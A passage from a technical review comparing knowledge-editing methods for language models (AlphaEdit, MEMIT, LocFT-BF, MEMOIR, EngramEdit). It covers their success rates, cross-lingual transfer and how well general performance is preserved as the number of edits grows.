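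The choice of model matters at least as much. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 3,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, the average score on five general tasks fell from 57.3% to 54.7% in Llama 3 8B but from 58.5% to 16.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit's good results on Llama 3 are therefore weak evidence that it is safe for other models.

### Effects in other languages

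A model edited in English may still give the old answer in another language. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* made English edits to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the same facts in four other languages. When AlphaEdit was used on edits from CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The last three figures could overstate the transfer, because a model that never knew a fact in one of those languages might favour the new answer about half the time even without the edit.

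Part of the explanation is the coefficient p from the single-edit formula, the share of an edit's residual that reaches another key. Between the English and German keys for the same fact, p peaked at around 0.4. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

There is also a mismatch in what the edit writes. Let r₁ be the residual in English and r₂ the change that the other language needs. Splitting r₂ into γr₁ and a part r⊥ at right angles to r₁ gives

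squared error / |r₁|² = (γ − p)² + |r⊥|²/|r₁|².

The second term was usually the main obstacle, and better agreement between the keys can't reduce it. Training the model to give translations more similar keys raised p, but it improved transfer only in some cases and somewhat reduced performance on other tasks.

A batch of English edits could transfer too weakly to correct a fact in Hindi and still disturb the model's Hindi. When MEMIT made many edits at once, the combined weight of the unrelated edits at the Hindi and Urdu keys was 8 to 20 times that of the matching edits, compared with 4 to 5 times for German. A sample of keys from English Wikipedia would do little to prevent this. How much the disturbance harms the model's general performance in Hindi has not been measured.

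### Fine-tuning one layer on all the edits

A simpler alternative is to fine-tune one well-chosen part of the network. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has a bad reputation as an editing method because of the order in which earlier studies trained on the facts. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly raised one method's success in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. General performance was still poor, but training on several facts at a time improved it considerably.

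Their method, LocFT-BF, combines this training with a search for the best place to edit. (Ikram and colleagues call it LocBF-FT, and it is the single-layer fine-tuning they compare with CrispEdit.) For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the search selected the second feed-forward matrix of one layer. After 3,000 zsRE edits, success under WILD was 99% in both models, and general performance stayed within 0.6 points of its original level, while in Mistral 7B general performance fell by 2.1 points. After 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, success was 99.8% and general performance had fallen from 64.8% to 62.5%.

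These results are the best of any direct weight edit here, but they provide little evidence about untested abilities. The researchers chose the place to edit partly by its scores on mathematics, MMLU and translation, three of the five tasks in their measure of general performance. Other abilities may have fared worse. Anand's test would be a good check, because the cautious LoRA was also fine-tuning that left MMLU intact.

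Paraphrase success was lower than edit success. It was about 75% on zsRE for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but on CounterFact, which puts irrelevant text before the test prompt, it was 33.2% for Llama 3 and 11.8% for Qwen2.5. Adding such text to the training examples helped. LocFT-BF must also store all earlier edits and retrain on them when new ones arrive. This makes it somewhat unfair to compare it with editors that process each batch once, especially since Liu and colleagues found that older methods also do much better when they process all the edits together.

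Ikram and colleagues, using the same method and also testing under WILD, measured much lower success rates of 69.5% after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B and 53.5% after 10,000, or 11.5% without the instruction in the prompt. They attribute this to the limited capacity of a single layer. That is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues also made their 100,000 edits in one layer and nearly all succeeded, including in Llama 3 8B. A more likely reason is that Yang and colleagues added an end marker to every target answer, which taught the model to stop. Running both versions with and without the marker would settle this. General performance barely fell in either study.

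### Keeping edits outside the original weights

*MEMOIR* leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, beside one feed-forward matrix. Each edit uses 4,096 of the new matrix's 14,336 columns in Llama 3 8B. The choice depends on which inputs to the layer are most active for the prompt, so similar prompts tend to select similar columns. The system stores the selection for every edit and compares each new prompt's selection with the stored ones. If the closest match overlaps by at least 40%, the model uses that edit's columns. Otherwise it does not use the new matrix.

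Like *SCAN*'s gate, this switch protects every ability, measured or not, whenever it stays off. No constraint on the original weights can do that. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 94%, paraphrase success 85% and locality 100%. After 15,000 edits, they were 87%, 78% and 98%. Without the matching step, locality after 1,000 edits fell to 68%, so most of the protection came from the switch rather than the separate columns.

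*MEMOIR* probably measured efficacy with teacher forcing, because it follows the evaluation used for WISE, whose success rate fell steeply under free generation. Its locality tests also used short questions. *MEMOIR* averages the layer's inputs over the whole prompt before comparing them, so a long document might keep the switch off when the question is about an edited fact, or turn it on when the question is unrelated. The paper reports no test of either possibility, and both matter for models that read retrieved documents.

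The extra matrix has about 59 million entries, the same as the one beside it. A run of 1,000 edits takes roughly three hours on one high-end processor, and the stored selections grow with every edit. The layer may also be able to hold only a limited number of edits, since they all share it.

Some recent models already contain a suitable memory. They look up a learned vector for each short sequence of words, called an n-gram, and combine it with the rest of the computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits only these vectors. It first finds the change in the memory's output that produces the new answer, then spreads that change over the n-grams in several wordings of the fact. The formula closely resembles MEMIT's, with a larger penalty for changing short or common n-grams because they appear in more unrelated text.

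After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model LongCat-Flash-Lite, efficacy was 99.5% and paraphrase success was 97.0%. The score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its original average on six general tasks. The largest loss was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Most of this protection seems to come from where the edits are made. Plain fine-tuning of the vectors at the subject's last word also scored 85.2% on unrelated facts and largely preserved general performance. But it succeeded on only 59.1% of paraphrases, so *EngramEdit*'s more elaborate calculation mainly helps edits carry over to other wordings.

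In principle, text that contains none of the changed n-grams produces exactly the same output as before. But real models save space by storing the vectors in tables where unrelated n-grams can share entries, so changing the vector for one n-gram can also affect text that contains another. The lookup also depends on wording rather than meaning. A change to "10 yards" would not affect "12 yards", while a change to "yards" alone would also affect sentences about back yards. Cai and colleagues found that over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed vector, so one can predict where most of the damage will appear.

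The main drawback of *EngramEdit* is that the model must have this kind of memory from the start. Raunak and Menezes's translation model does not, so it would need new training before *EngramEdit* could be applied. *MEMOIR* would be easier to add to an existing encoder, but its experiments covered only models without a separate encoder.
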